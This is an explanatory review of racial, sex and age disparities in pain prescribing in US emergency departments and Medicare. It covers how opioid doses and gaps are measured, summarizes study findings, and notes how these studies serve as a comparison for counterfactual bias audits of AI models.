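# Racial, Sex and Age Differences in Pain Prescribing, and How They Bear on Audits of AI

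## What is a disparity in pain prescribing, and how is it measured?

Studies of differences in pain prescribing compare the medicines that clinicians give to patients of different races, sexes and ages who have the same complaint, such as back pain or a broken arm. Most of this research comes from the United States. A gap between two groups can arise because clinicians treat them differently without good reason, or because the groups have different injuries, want different treatments or go to different hospitals. Much of the disagreement in the field is about how much of the gap each cause explains. Researchers who test AI systems for bias in medical advice have recently begun to cite these clinical studies as a point of comparison.

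Disparities in treatment are harder to measure for pain than for blood pressure, because clinicians have no reading of pain to check the treatment against. An X-ray can show a fracture but not how much it hurts. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an unpleasant experience, both physical and emotional, that accompanies real or possible damage to the body's tissues or feels like the kind that does. It adds that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory nerves alone. Larsson and Eriksson (2026) report in *Beyond Pain Scores* that no single biological marker has reached routine clinical use and that clinicians still rely mainly on what patients tell them. One well-known candidate, a pattern of brain activity on MRI scans, distinguishes painful from painless stimuli well in the laboratory, but Fabregat-Cid, Escrivá-Matoses and De Andrés (2026) report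 in *From Association to Prediction* that its ability to predict patients' pain remains uncertain.

Clinicians rely on the pain score, which is the patient's own rating, usually from 0 to 10, as staff record it. Two patients in similar pain may give different numbers, staff do not always ask, and small children or people with dementia may be unable to give a number. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) holds that others should respect a person's report of pain. But respecting the report does not settle which drug to give, and that choice also depends on how the clinician judges the patient.

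*Unequal Treatment*, a 2002 report (print edition dated 2003) by the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, describes how doctors can misread patients. Doctors start with expectations about how ill a patient is likely to be, and those expectations differ by age, sex, social class and race. They then combine these expectations with what they learn during the visit, relying more on the expectations when the patient's signals are less clear.

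In a hypothetical example, two patients both report a pain of 8, but the doctor expects about 7 from people in one patient's group and about 5 from people in the other's. If the doctor gives the report 90% of the weight and the group expectation 10%, the two estimates are 7.9 and 7.7. If the report gets only half the weight, they are 7.5 and 6.5. The doctor bears neither patient any ill will, yet the gap is five times as wide, only because the doctor trusts the reports less.

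### The medicines and their doses

Opioids, such as morphine, oxycodone, hydrocodone and fentanyl, are pain medicines that act on opioid receptors. They can cause dependence, and they can slow breathing enough to kill. All other pain medicines are non-opioids, including acetaminophen (paracetamol) and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) such as ibuprofen.

*CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022), the US government's advice on treating adult outpatients, concludes that non-opioid treatments work at least as well as opioids for many common types of acute pain. It also finds that the risk of serious harm from opioids appears to rise with the dose, with no clear threshold below which there is no risk. NSAIDs carry their own risks to the heart, gut and kidneys. A lower opioid rate in one group is therefore not by itself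 evidence of worse care.

Opioids differ greatly in strength, so researchers convert doses to morphine milligram equivalents (MME) to compare them. They multiply the dose of each drug by a factor that reflects its potency relative to morphine. Dowell and colleagues list factors of 0.15 for codeine, 1 for hydrocodone, 1.5 for oxycodone and 5 for hydromorphone. A patient who takes 5 mg of hydrocodone four times a day and a patient who takes 10 mg of oxycodone twice a day both take 20 mg a day, but the first takes 20 MME and the second takes 30. The factors are estimates, because people differ in how their bodies handle each drug.

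There are at least four ways to compute "MME per day", and they appear together in the guidance for the NIH HEAL Initiative's *Morphine Milligram Equivalent (MME) Calculator* (2025), a US government tool for pain researchers. For example, a patient with one prescription for 30 MME a day on days 1 to 10 and another for 20 MME a day on days 6 to 15 is prescribed 500 MME in total.

- Dividing by the summed length of the two prescriptions (20 days) gives 25 MME a day.
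- Dividing by the calendar days that they cover (15, because they overlap) gives 33.
- Dividing by a fixed study window of 30 days gives 17.
- Taking the highest single day gives 50.

The choice of denominator can create or erase a gap between groups. If doctors prescribe two groups the same daily dose but for fewer days in one group, a study that divides the total dose by a fixed period will find a difference, but one that divides it by the days covered will not.

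The HEAL calculator does not accept intravenous opioids, because researchers have validated its conversion factors only for oral drugs and a few other forms, such as skin patches. Emergency departments often give opioids intravenously, so anyone adding up those doses has to take the conversion ratios from elsewhere.

### What the studies count

The broadest outcome is whether a patient got any pain medicine (an analgesic). A narrower one is whether the patient got an opioid. The choice of outcome can change the result. If doctors give an analgesic to 80 of every 100 patients in each of two groups, but give an opioid to 50 of every 100 in one group and 30 in the other, a study of analgesics will find equal treatment and a study of opioids will find a gap of 20 percentage points.

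Other studies compare doses, but most include only patients who got an opioid, which can mislead. Suppose doctors give one group opioids for moderate pain and another group opioids only for severe pain. The treated patients in the second group are in worse pain on average, so their average dose may well be higher, even though the group as a whole gets less. Waiting time, usually the minutes from arrival to the first dose, has a similar weakness because patients who never get a drug have no waiting time to count.

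Length of supply is a less straightforward measure than it looks, because it depends on how many tablets a day the patient is assumed to take. *Evaluation of a novel metric for personalized opioid prescribing after hospitalization* describes a patient sent home with 42 tablets of morphine and instructions to take one every four hours as needed. At six tablets a day, that is a 7-day supply. But if the patient took only one tablet in the last 24 hours in hospital, the tablets would last 42 days at that rate. Studies would therefore describe this prescription very differently depending on whether they used the label or the patient's recent need.

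Doses calculated from health records depend heavily on assumptions. *Complexities and approaches for deriving longitudinal daily morphine milligram equivalents* used 16,071 prescriptions from such records. For 59.5% of them, it assumed that patients took an as-needed drug as often as the label allowed, and for another 16.9% it assumed a 30-day supply because the record lacked the instructions or the quantity. It also assumed that every patient filled and finished every prescription. These assumptions matter little in a comparison if they are equally wrong for both groups. But if one group more often leaves prescriptions unfilled, for instance because of cost, the calculated doses will overstate what that group took.

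That problem mostly disappears for drugs given in the hospital, where a nurse records each dose. The HEAL guidance accordingly treats drugs taken in hospital as actual exposure and prescriptions to take home as potential exposure. Doctors also worry more about misuse when they prescribe opioids to take home, because staff can watch a patient given morphine in the emergency department, but the doctor may never again see a patient who leaves with a bottle of tablets. A group could therefore get equal treatment in the hospital but fewer opioids to take home, and a study that combines the two would obscure this difference.

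### From two rates to one number

Suppose clinicians give an opioid to 50% of patients in group A and 40% in group B. There are several correct ways to state the gap.

The absolute gap is 10 percentage points, meaning that for every 100 patients in each group, 10 fewer get the drug in group B than in group A. The relative difference is 20%, because 40 is 20% less than 50. The odds of getting the drug are the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it. That is 50/50, or 1, for group A and 40/60, or 0.67, for group B. Dividing B's odds by A's gives an odds ratio of 0.67.

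If 50% of group A and 40% of group B get a drug, group B is 20% less likely to get it, but the odds ratio is 0.67, which readers tend to misread as "33% less likely". The odds ratio exaggerates the gap because odds are the treated share divided by the untreated share, and as the treated share falls from 50 to 40, the untreated share rises from 50 to 60. The odds ratio stays close to the ratio of the rates for rare treatments, where the untreated share hardly changes, but differs from it much more for common ones.

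| Rate in group A | Rate in group B | Gap in points | Relative difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2 | 20% lower | 0.78 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 | 20% lower | 0.67 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 | 11% lower | 0.44 |

Relative differences can also mislead, because they depend on whether one counts the patients who get the drug or those who don't. In the last row, group B is both 11% less likely to get the drug and twice as likely to go without it (20% against 10%).

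Odds ratios are common in this literature because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. Researchers use it to compute an adjusted difference, the gap that remains when the model holds other recorded factors fixed. Two studies with the same odds ratio can have quite different gaps in prescribing rates, so readers need to know one group's rate to convert the ratio into a gap. An odds ratio of 0.67 means a gap of 10 percentage points if group A's rate is 50%, but only about 3 points if it is 10% and about 4 if it is 90%.

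### Difference, disparity and discrimination

A difference is any gap between groups. A disparity is the part of that gap that legitimate reasons don't explain, and the main difficulty is deciding which reasons are legitimate. Discrimination is unequal treatment because of group membership.

Later work most often starts from the Institute of Medicine committee's definition. The committee defined a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to patients' clinical needs, their preferences, the appropriateness of the treatment or their access to care. It attributed disparities to discrimination and to the way health systems work, together with the laws and rules around them. It counted the effects of prejudice, stereotypes and clinical uncertainty as discrimination, so a doctor who relies on expectations because the clinical signal is weak would be discriminating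 in this sense. The committee stressed that these are not legal definitions, since some laws are based on intent and others on unequal impact. It wrote only about race and ethnicity. The scheme also applies to sex and age, though a doctor has more medical reasons to treat an 85-year-old differently from a 30-year-old.

The committee used "preference" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, counting only choices that rest on a full and accurate understanding of the options. A patient who turns down an opioid after a clear explanation of its benefits and risks is expressing a preference. If patients turn one down because nobody supplied an interpreter, their refusals don't count as preferences, and the resulting gap in prescribing may be part of the disparity.

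People disagree more about whether differences in access to care count as disparities. Imagine two hospitals, one that gives opioids to 60% of patients and another that gives them to 40%, each regardless of race. If 80% of white patients go to the first and 80% of Black patients go to the second, the overall rates are 56% and 44%, even though no doctor has treated anyone differently because of race. If Black patients went to the second hospital because distance or insurance kept them from the first, the 12-point gap would be due to access and would not count as a disparity under the committee's definition. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) would count it, since the web page for its *National Healthcare Quality and Disparities Report* includes differences in access in its definition of disparities. The committee's definition can also be read in more than one way. McGuire,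 Alegria and Cook (2006) applied it by adjusting for patients' health but counting the effects of income as part of the disparity, and found larger gaps than the usual methods give.

Jackson, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *The Target Study*, call the factors that a definition accepts as legitimate "allowable", and they treat the choice of these factors as a moral judgment that data cannot settle. An equal prescribing rate is not always the right target. In the National Academies' *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024), a later committee preferred the term "inequities" for avoidable and unfair differences, and argued that patients with the same diagnosis may need different treatment. If one group has worse pain but gets opioids at the same rate as everyone else, there may still be a disparity even though the difference in rates is zero.

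A counterfactual audit tests a language model, an AI system that answers in text, for discrimination. The auditor gives the model the same patient case several times, changing only the patient's stated race, sex or age, and compares the recommendations. Diagnosis and pain score stay the same, so they cannot explain a gap. Leavitt (2026), writing about studies of human decisions in *Which Effect of Race?*, calls the result of such a design an all-else-equal effect, and notes that letting traits linked to race vary along with it would answer a different question. An audit can establish that a model treats two otherwise identical patients differently, but auditors have to cite clinical studies for whether clinicians do the same, and by how much.

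## Do emergency departments give Black, Hispanic and Asian patients fewer opioids?

Research on this question started with broken bones, because an X-ray confirms the injury and nobody doubts that it hurts. *Ethnicity as a Risk Factor for Inadequate Emergency Department Analgesia* (Todd, Samaroo and Hoffman, 1993) reviewed two years of records from the UCLA Emergency Medicine Center in Los Angeles. It included patients aged 15 to 55 with a single fresh fracture of a long bone, such as one in the thigh or forearm, and excluded anyone who was drunk or confused. That left 31 Hispanic and 108 non-Hispanic white patients. The Hispanic patients were 2.12 times as likely to get no pain medicine at all (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 3.32, roughly the range of true values that fit the data). Given the group sizes, these figures imply that about 55% of Hispanic patients and 26% of white patients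 got none.

The Hispanic patients were also less likely to speak English or have insurance, and more of them had been injured at work. These differences didn't explain the gap. When Todd and colleagues adjusted for several factors at once, ethnicity remained the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 7.46. However, odds ratios exaggerate gaps in common outcomes, and with only 139 patients the estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 25.

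Todd, Deaton and colleagues (2000, *Ethnicity and analgesic practice*) then compared Black and white patients with fractures at a hospital in Atlanta. This time they removed ethnic identifiers from the records before a physician reviewed them for injury details and a nurse for the drugs given, so that a patient's race could not sway either reviewer. Of the 127 Black patients, 43% got no analgesic in the emergency department, compared with 26% of the 90 white patients. The charts recorded similar complaints of pain in both groups.

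Both studies counted any analgesic, and each covered a single hospital. National surveys that count opioids separately have found a somewhat different gap.

### The national surveys

Most of the national figures come from the National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey (NHAMCS), in which the US government samples hospital visits across the country and records the drugs patients got. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Department Analgesic Prescription* (Tamayo-Sarver, Hinze and colleagues, 2003) used survey data from 1997 to 1999 and found no link between race and whether patients got an analgesic. But Black patients with migraine or back pain were less likely than white patients to get an opioid. For long-bone fractures, there was no significant difference by race. According to AHRQ's summary of the study, between one-sixth and one-third of patients with these three conditions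 got no analgesic.

Mark Pletcher and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, studied a longer period, covering more than 150,000 pain-related visits from 1993 to 2005. UCSF's *Blacks, Hispanics less likely to get strong pain drugs in emergency rooms* (2008) reports that 31% of white patients got an opioid, against 28% of Asian, 24% of Hispanic and 23% of Black patients. Non-white patients got non-opioids more often (36%, against 26% of white patients), so the groups differed less in whether they got a drug than in which drug they got.

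Pletcher's team reported that the differences were greatest among patients in severe pain, of whom 52% of white patients got an opioid, compared with 42% of Hispanic and 39% of Black patients. The Black-white gap was 13 percentage points in severe pain and 8 points overall, but the relative difference was nearly the same. Black patients were about 25% less likely than white patients to get an opioid in severe pain and 26% less likely overall. Patients of every race are more likely to get an opioid when their pain is severe, so a roughly constant relative difference produces a larger gap in percentage points.

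Opioid use in emergency departments rose from 23% to 37% of pain visits over those years. Pletcher had hoped that national efforts to improve pain treatment would shrink the gap, but it did not shrink. He saw no evidence that non-white patients arrived with milder or different pain, and concluded that doctors were undertreating them. But the study was not designed to find the causes, and whether the lower rate was undertreatment depends on which patients needed an opioid.

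*Racial and ethnic disparities in opioid use for adolescents* (Phan, Tomaszewski and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in younger patients, using NHAMCS visits from 2006 to 2016 by patients aged 11 to 21. White patients got an opioid at 21.6% of visits, Hispanic patients at 17.4% and Black patients at 15.2%. These rates are low partly because they include visits for reasons other than pain. After adjusting for pain score, diagnosis, age, sex, region and payment method, the odds ratios relative to white patients were 0.68 for Black patients and 0.80 for Hispanic patients. With a white rate of 21.6%, an odds ratio of 0.68 implies a Black rate of about 16%, so the adjustment removed very little of the raw gap.

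Phan and colleagues also compared patients within each pain level, this time without adjusting for anything else. They found no significant gap among patients with no pain or mild pain. The odds ratio for Black patients was 0.74 in moderate pain and 0.58 in severe pain.

### Is the gap wider when the diagnosis is less certain?

To explain why race mattered for back pain and migraine but not for fractures, Tamayo-Sarver's team proposed that prescribing an opioid requires the doctor to trust the patient. A fracture shows on an X-ray, but with back pain the doctor often has little beyond the patient's account and may wonder whether the patient wants relief or the drug. This fits the mechanism described in *Unequal Treatment*, in which doctors rely more on their expectations about a group when the clinical evidence is weak.

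Singhal, Tien and Hsia (2016) tested this idea in *Racial-Ethnic Disparities in Opioid Prescriptions at Emergency Department Visits*. They chose three complaints that doctors associate with drug-seeking (toothache, back pain and abdominal pain) and two conditions that simple tests can confirm (long-bone fractures and kidney stones). They predicted a racial gap for the three complaints but not for the two conditions. They also predicted a wider gap for opioids to take home than for opioids given in the department, since doctors need to trust patients more to send them home with tablets. They used NHAMCS data on visits by adults aged 18 to 65 from 2007 to 2011. The table gives their odds ratios for Black patients compared with white patients, adjusted for pain severity, age, sex, insurance and several other factors, with confidence intervals in brackets.

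| Condition | Visits in sample | Opioid in the department | Opioid to take home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 9,497 | 0.50 (0.42–0.59) | 0.56 (0.46–0.68) |
| Back pain | 3,691 | 0.58 (0.45–0.73) | 0.67 (0.51–0.89) |
| Toothache | 1,756 | 1.01 (0.73–1.41) | 0.82 (0.61–1.10) |
| Long-bone fracture | 594 | 0.83 (0.42–1.64) | 0.79 (0.42–1.48) |
| Kidney stones | 890 | 0.88 (0.47–1.64) | 0.81 (0.42–1.57) |

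The results matched the first prediction for abdominal pain and back pain but not for toothache, even though people who seek drugs often complain of toothache. The second prediction also failed. For back pain and abdominal pain, the gap was no wider for take-home tablets than for drugs given in the department, and if anything it was slightly narrower.

The survey found no significant difference for fractures or kidney stones, but it could easily have missed a real one. Black patients made about 14% of the fracture visits and 6% of the kidney stone visits, or roughly 85 and 55 visits. The confidence intervals are so wide that 1, which would mean no difference, and 0.67, the back pain figure, both fall well inside them.

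For Hispanic patients, Singhal and colleagues found only one significant gap, in take-home opioids for abdominal pain (odds ratio 0.79).

Other studies did find gaps in pain treatment for fractures. Todd twice found large gaps, though in the use of any analgesic rather than opioids specifically. In the NHAMCS data on fracture patients aged 11 to 21, white patients got opioids more often than Black or Hispanic patients.

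Evidence from adults with back pain and abdominal pain therefore gives decent support to the claim that uncertainty widens the gap. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a visible injury removes the gap, because patients with fractures seem to face a gap in some hospitals and years but not in others.

### Appendicitis

Abdominal pain has many causes, so a racial gap in its treatment could arise because the groups come in with different illnesses. Minority patients are more likely to use the emergency department as their usual source of care, so more of them may arrive with something minor. *Racial Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Appendicitis in Emergency Departments* (Goyal, Kuppermann and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by including only patients aged 21 or younger who were diagnosed with appendicitis, using NHAMCS data from 2003 to 2010.

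Black and white children were about equally likely to get some analgesic (55% and 57%), but 21% of Black children got an opioid, compared with 43% of white children. Black children were much more likely to get only a non-opioid (34% compared with 14%). After adjustment for pain score, triage level, age, sex, ethnicity and insurance, Black children's odds of getting an opioid were 0.2 times those of white children. Among children in severe pain, 25% of Black children and 58% of white children got an opioid. Goyal and colleagues suggest that clinicians recognize pain equally in both groups but treat it with different drugs.

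Distrust about take-home tablets doesn't easily explain this gap, because none of these children went home from the emergency department. Race also doesn't seem to be standing in for ethnicity, since the study found no significant gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic children. The direction of the racial gap is clearer than its size, because Black children made up only about 9% of the sample. The interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.06 to 0.8, so the gap could be anywhere from enormous to small.

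In NHAMCS, someone other than the patient usually decides which race to record. Goyal and colleagues point out that this may be less of a flaw than it seems, because clinicians' behavior depends on how they perceive the patient.

### Back pain and abdominal pain in single hospitals

In national data, Black patients may get fewer opioids because they go to hospitals that give fewer to everybody. Studies of a single hospital rule out that explanation, because all the patients went to the same hospital, but their results can't be assumed to hold for the whole country.

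Dickason, Chauhan and colleagues (*Racial Differences in Opiate Administration for Pain Relief*, 2015) reviewed the charts of adults with back pain, migraine or a long-bone fracture at an urban university hospital in the Midwest between 2007 and 2011. Most of the hospital's patients were Black. For back pain, 86% of both Black and white patients got an analgesic, either in the department or as a prescription. Of those, 50% of Black patients and 72% of white patients got an opioid. The team found no significant gap in opioids for migraine or fractures, but these groups were much smaller, with 238 and 373 patients compared with 1,850 for back pain.

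Dickason and colleagues found that white patients' odds of receiving an opioid were 2.41 times those of Black patients, after adjusting for triage level, age and some physician characteristics. They converted this to a ratio of rates, 1.49, which is easier to interpret. They did not adjust for pain scores, so some of the difference could reflect how much pain the patients reported.

*Racial Disparities in Opioid Analgesia Administration Among Adult Emergency Department Patients* (Jarman, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,367 adults who came to one academic hospital in California with abdominal, flank or pelvic pain in 2019 and 2020. Its data include pain scores and patients' own reports of their race. Compared with white patients, the unadjusted odds ratios for getting an opioid were 0.89 for Hispanic patients, 0.79 for Black patients and 0.77 for Asian patients. Since 44% of all patients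 got an opioid, these ratios imply that about 46% of white patients, 43% of Hispanic patients and 40% of Black and Asian patients got one.

Adjusting for age, sex, triage level, pain score and recent visits widened the gaps, to odds ratios of 0.73, 0.62 and 0.64. Adjustment usually shrinks a gap, so the widening means that, on the recorded factors taken together, the non-white patients looked more likely to need an opioid than the white patients did. With a rate of 46% among white patients, an odds ratio of 0.62 is a gap of about 11 percentage points, nearly twice the raw gap.

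Black patients at this hospital were also a little less likely to get a non-opioid (odds ratio 0.85). This seems to contradict the national surveys, in which Black patients got non-opioids more often. The difference may be partly due to how the studies counted non-opioids. Jarman and colleagues counted them whether or not the patient also got an opioid, whereas Goyal's team, for example, counted them only when the patient got nothing stronger.

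They also looked separately at the 362 patients who had surgery within a day of arriving, whose pain had an undeniable cause. They describe the racial association as weaker in this group, but their adjusted figures give little support for that. The odds ratios for Black patients (0.55) and Hispanic patients (0.48) were both further from 1 than in the full sample, and only the ratio for Asian patients (0.92) was close to 1. The main change was that the estimates were less precise, with an interval of 0.22 to 1.40 for Black patients. These results give no good reason to think that certainty about the diagnosis closed the gap.

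Differences between hospitals still matter nationally. *Analgesic access for acute abdominal pain* (Shah, Zogg and colleagues, 2015) analyzed five years of NHAMCS data and found that Black patients with abdominal pain had 22% lower odds of getting any analgesic. The gaps were mostly in the hospitals that treated the largest shares of minority patients and of patients in severe pain.

### The studies that found no gap

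Several fracture studies found no racial difference in pain treatment. In 2002, Fuentes, Kohn and Neighbor reported no association between race or ethnicity and analgesia for fractures. Kohn later co-wrote Pletcher's national study, which did find a gap, so the conflicting results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

*No racial or ethnic disparity in treatment of long-bone fractures* (Bijur, Bérard and colleagues, 2008), the first of two New York studies by Polly Bijur and colleagues, reviewed 449 charts. It found that 23% of Hispanic patients, 31% of Black patients and 26% of white patients received no analgesic. After adjustment, Hispanic patients were if anything slightly less likely than white patients to go without, and the top of the interval (1.47) excludes the doubling that Todd found in Los Angeles. The result for Black patients is less conclusive. Their adjusted risk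 of going without was 1.31 times that of white patients, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.03, which easily includes Todd's Atlanta figure of 1.66.

The second study, *Race, ethnicity, and management of pain from long-bone fractures* (Bijur, Bérard and colleagues, 2008), enrolled 345 adults as they arrived at two urban teaching hospitals between 2002 and 2006. In each group, 14% to 16% of patients received no analgesic. About 74% of Hispanic patients, 69% of white patients and 66% of Black patients received opioids. These rates did not differ significantly, and neither did dose, waiting time or pain relief. But the study had only 98 Black and 70 white patients, so the true opioid rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 percentage points lower than the rate for white patients to 11 points higher.

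These studies differ from Todd's in more than size. According to the physicians' digest NEJM Clinician, the clinicians in the second study knew that researchers were studying their use of analgesics for fractures, but not that the study was about ethnicity. Doctors who know they are being studied may treat everyone more carefully. The researchers also enrolled a convenience sample, meaning the patients who were easy to reach rather than every patient who qualified.

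The hospitals may have been better at treating pain. About 85% of patients in the second study got an analgesic, compared with 57% of Black and 74% of white patients in Atlanta some years earlier. David Esses, one of Bijur's co-authors, worked at Montefiore Medical Center. ABC13 reported in 2008 that Montefiore treated pain aggressively and was developing protocols that set starting doses and times to check on patients. Esses thought such standards might eliminate racial disparities. If he is right, the New York results and Todd's results can both be correct, because doctors in a department that treats nearly everyone have less discretion over who gets treated.

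Some studies of children's fractures have also produced null results, including a large one. *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures* (Jehle, Paul and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study of 6,441 visits to several hospitals between 2012 and 2019 that found no significant racial difference in opioid prescriptions.

### Has the gap narrowed?

For pain in general, Thompson, Stathi and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in Racial Inequalities*, analyzed 203,854 visits by Black and white patients in the national survey from 1999 to 2020. Doctors prescribed an opioid at 40% of visits by white patients and 32% of visits by Black patients, and Black patients were 1.25 times as likely to get only non-opioids. Adjusting for insurance, region and the type and severity of pain changed little. Using a flexible curve fitted to the yearly figures, the team found no meaningful change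 in the gap over the period, while opioid prescribing in the United States first rose and then fell.

*Racial disparities in opioid administration and prescribing in the emergency department* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used only the survey's 2018 data and found an adjusted odds ratio of 0.55 for Black patients, although the gap appeared only for certain types of pain. Epic Research's *Black patients are administered opioid pain medications less often* also found a gap, using a much larger set of hospital records. Those records come from a database of more than 256 million patients that Epic, a medical records company, runs with its client hospitals.

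Among the young patients in Phan's study, the gap in opioid use between Black and white patients shrank from 8 percentage points in 2006–2011 to 4.4 in 2012–2016. But opioid use fell in both groups, and the relative gap shrank much less. Black patients were 32% less likely than white patients to receive opioids in the earlier period and 26% less likely in the later one. The difference between Hispanic and white patients was no longer significant in the later period.

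The best evidence of a gap closing comes from fractures. Jehle and colleagues used records from 57 US healthcare organizations and matched Black and white patients on age and sex. In 2003–2008, 14.4% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients with long-bone fractures got an opioid within about a day. In 2018–2023 the figures were 45.8% and 46.9%, and in 2021–2023 they were 45.0% and 44.8%. The 2021–2023 comparison included tens of thousands of patients, so its finding of almost no gap is far more precise than a null result from any of the small studies.

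The trend is less certain than the most recent figures, because the early rates look too low to be real. Singhal's team found that about 62% of adults with long-bone fractures got an opioid in the emergency department in 2007–2011, while the rate in Jehle's records was 20% to 25% for 2008–2013. Part of that difference arises because Jehle's team included all ages and excluded patients with earlier opioid prescriptions, but the main reason is probably that many hospitals' older records are missing drugs. If hospitals with more Black patients had worse records, some of the early gap, and some of the narrowing, would be an artifact. Jehle's team also had no pain scores and could not tell which hospital each patient went to, and most of the organizations were large academic centers, which may not be typical.

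Hispanic patients with fractures still receive opioids less often than white patients. *Analgesia Disparities in Hispanic vs White Patients with Long Bone Fractures*, from January 2026, applies similar methods to 64 healthcare organizations. In 2004–2009, 10.4% of Hispanic patients and 21.4% of white patients received opioids. By 2019–2024 the rates were 42.0% and 49.3%. For fractures of the femur, the latest rates were 66.7% and 77.7%. The gaps have narrowed, but 11 points is a large difference for an injury that nearly always needs strong pain relief.

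### What the pooled estimates add

*Time to take stock* (Meghani, Byun and Gallagher, 2012) combined American studies from 1989 to 2011, including some from outside emergency departments. For pain that did not come from injury or surgery, the pooled odds ratio for getting an opioid, compared with white patients, was 0.66 for Black patients and 0.70 for Hispanic patients. If half of white patients get an opioid, those ratios mean that about 40% of Black patients and 41% of Hispanic patients do. For pain from injury or surgery, Black patients still got fewer opioids, though the gap was smaller, and Hispanic patients showed no significant gap. The pooled data support the idea that gaps are wider when the cause of pain is less visible. The 2026 fracture figures are a reason to doubt the finding of no significant gap for Hispanic patients.

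*Racial and ethnic disparities in the management of acute pain* (Lee, Le Saux and colleagues, 2019) pooled 14 studies of whether emergency department patients in acute pain received any analgesic, opioid or not. The odds ratio was 0.60 for Black patients (interval 0.43 to 0.83) and 0.75 for Hispanic patients (0.52 to 1.09, not significant). This gap is larger than the national surveys suggest, since Tamayo-Sarver's team found no difference in whether patients received an analgesic. The 14 studies covered fewer than 12,000 patients in total, far fewer than a single large NHAMCS analysis, so the estimate mostly reflects smaller studies of particular places and injuries.

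Lee and colleagues called for research on groups other than Black and Hispanic patients. Evidence on Asian patients is limited. Pletcher's national data showed a gap of 3 percentage points before adjustment, while Jarman found a much larger gap after adjustment at one hospital in California.

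## Does the racial gap persist elsewhere in care, and among patients of the same doctor?

Black patients could get fewer opioids than white patients for two reasons. They may go to hospitals and doctors that prescribe less to everybody, or depend on insurers and pharmacies that make the drugs harder to get. Or the same doctor may prescribe differently to patients of different races. Most of the emergency department studies can't separate these explanations, and people also get pain medicine in other places.

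In the earlier example of two hospitals, 56% of white patients and 44% of Black patients got an opioid, only because the two groups mostly went to different hospitals. Suppose each hospital also gives its Black patients an opioid 5 percentage points less often than its white patients. The white rate stays at 56% and the Black rate falls to 39%. Of the 17-point gap, 12 points come from where the patients go and 5 from how each hospital treats them. Comparing patients within each hospital measures only the 5 points.

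Researchers can also compare patients of the same doctor. The statistical model gives each doctor a separate baseline rate, called a fixed effect, and estimates how far the doctor's patients of each race are above or below it. A doctor whose patients are all of one race adds nothing to the estimate of the racial gap.

A racial gap among one doctor's patients does not prove discrimination, because the patients may differ in their illnesses or in the treatment they want. A gap between clinics can still involve discrimination, for example if a clinic prescribes cautiously because most of its patients are Black.

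### The same health system

Nancy Morden and colleagues at Dartmouth compared Black and white patients within 310 American health systems, using Medicare claims from 2016 and 2017. The patients were aged 18 to 64, an age group that qualifies for Medicare mainly through disability. In a given year, 50.2% of Black patients and 52.2% of white patients filled at least one opioid prescription. But the mean annual dose was 36% lower for Black patients, at 5,190 MME compared with 8,082 MME for white patients. That averages about 14 MME a day against 22, or roughly 9.5 mg of oxycodone against 15 mg.

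A study that counted only who got an opioid would have found a gap of 2 percentage points, with an odds ratio of about 0.92, and might have concluded that the two groups were treated nearly equally. But an annual total does not show whether White patients took stronger drugs, more tablets a day, or the same tablets for more of the year.

Adjusting for patients' characteristics and state did not remove the gap in doses. White patients had the higher mean dose in 91% of the health systems, and in 75% their dose was at least 15% higher. *Study explores race inequity in opioid prescribing among US health systems* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that Black and white patients' use of different systems does not explain most of the difference, and that the gap remained among patients of the same team of clinicians. The comparison within systems cannot establish the second claim, because a large system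 employs many doctors and its Black and white patients may see different ones. Morden thinks the findings probably reflect racial bias throughout the course of care, but Medicare claims contain no pain scores that could be used to test this.

Froedtert & the Medical College of Wisconsin, in Milwaukee, was one of the few systems where Black patients got more opioids than white patients. In *Drivers of Opioid Prescriptions for Medicare Patients at an Urban Tertiary Center*, Biesboer, Al Tannir and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason among 17,105 of its Medicare patients who were prescribed an opioid. Black patients averaged 4.4 prescriptions over the year and white patients 2.9. Adjusting for age, sex, readmission risk and individual diagnoses cut the difference from 1.43 prescriptions to 0.08, which was no longer significant.

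Two diagnoses account for about 0.9 of the 1.43 extra prescriptions. Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, affected 4.8% of the Black patients and almost none of the white patients, and patients who had it got about 10 more prescriptions than otherwise similar patients. A recorded diagnosis of drug abuse was also more common among Black patients (13.8% against 5.4%) and was associated with about 5 more prescriptions. The 0.9 comes from multiplying the racial difference in each diagnosis's frequency by the extra prescriptions associated with it, then adding the two results.

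Sickle cell disease raises Black patients' average dose, so a comparison that ignores it will understate how much less other Black patients get. This makes the national gap harder to explain by that disease.

### The same doctor

Ly (2021), in *Association of Patient Race and Ethnicity With Differences in Opioid Prescribing*, compared patients of the same primary care doctor. The national visit surveys record too few visits per doctor for this, so he used Medicare claims from 2007 to 2014. The claims covered 274,771 patients aged 66 or older with new low back pain, seen by 63,494 doctors. Pain counted as new if the patient had no back pain diagnosis and had filled no opioid prescription in the previous year. Ly checked whether the patient got an opioid from that doctor in the following year.

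The table gives the raw rates and then the rates among patients of the same doctor. Ly also adjusted the second set for age, sex, disability, other illnesses and two markers of low income.

| Group | Opioid, raw | Opioid, same doctor | NSAID, raw | NSAID, same doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12.1% | 11.5% | 22.7% | 23.8% |
| Black | 10.9% | 9.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Hispanic | 9.2% | 10.5% | 37.1% | 27.6% |
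| Asian or Pacific Islander | 6.3% | 8.8% | 38.8% | 25.4% |

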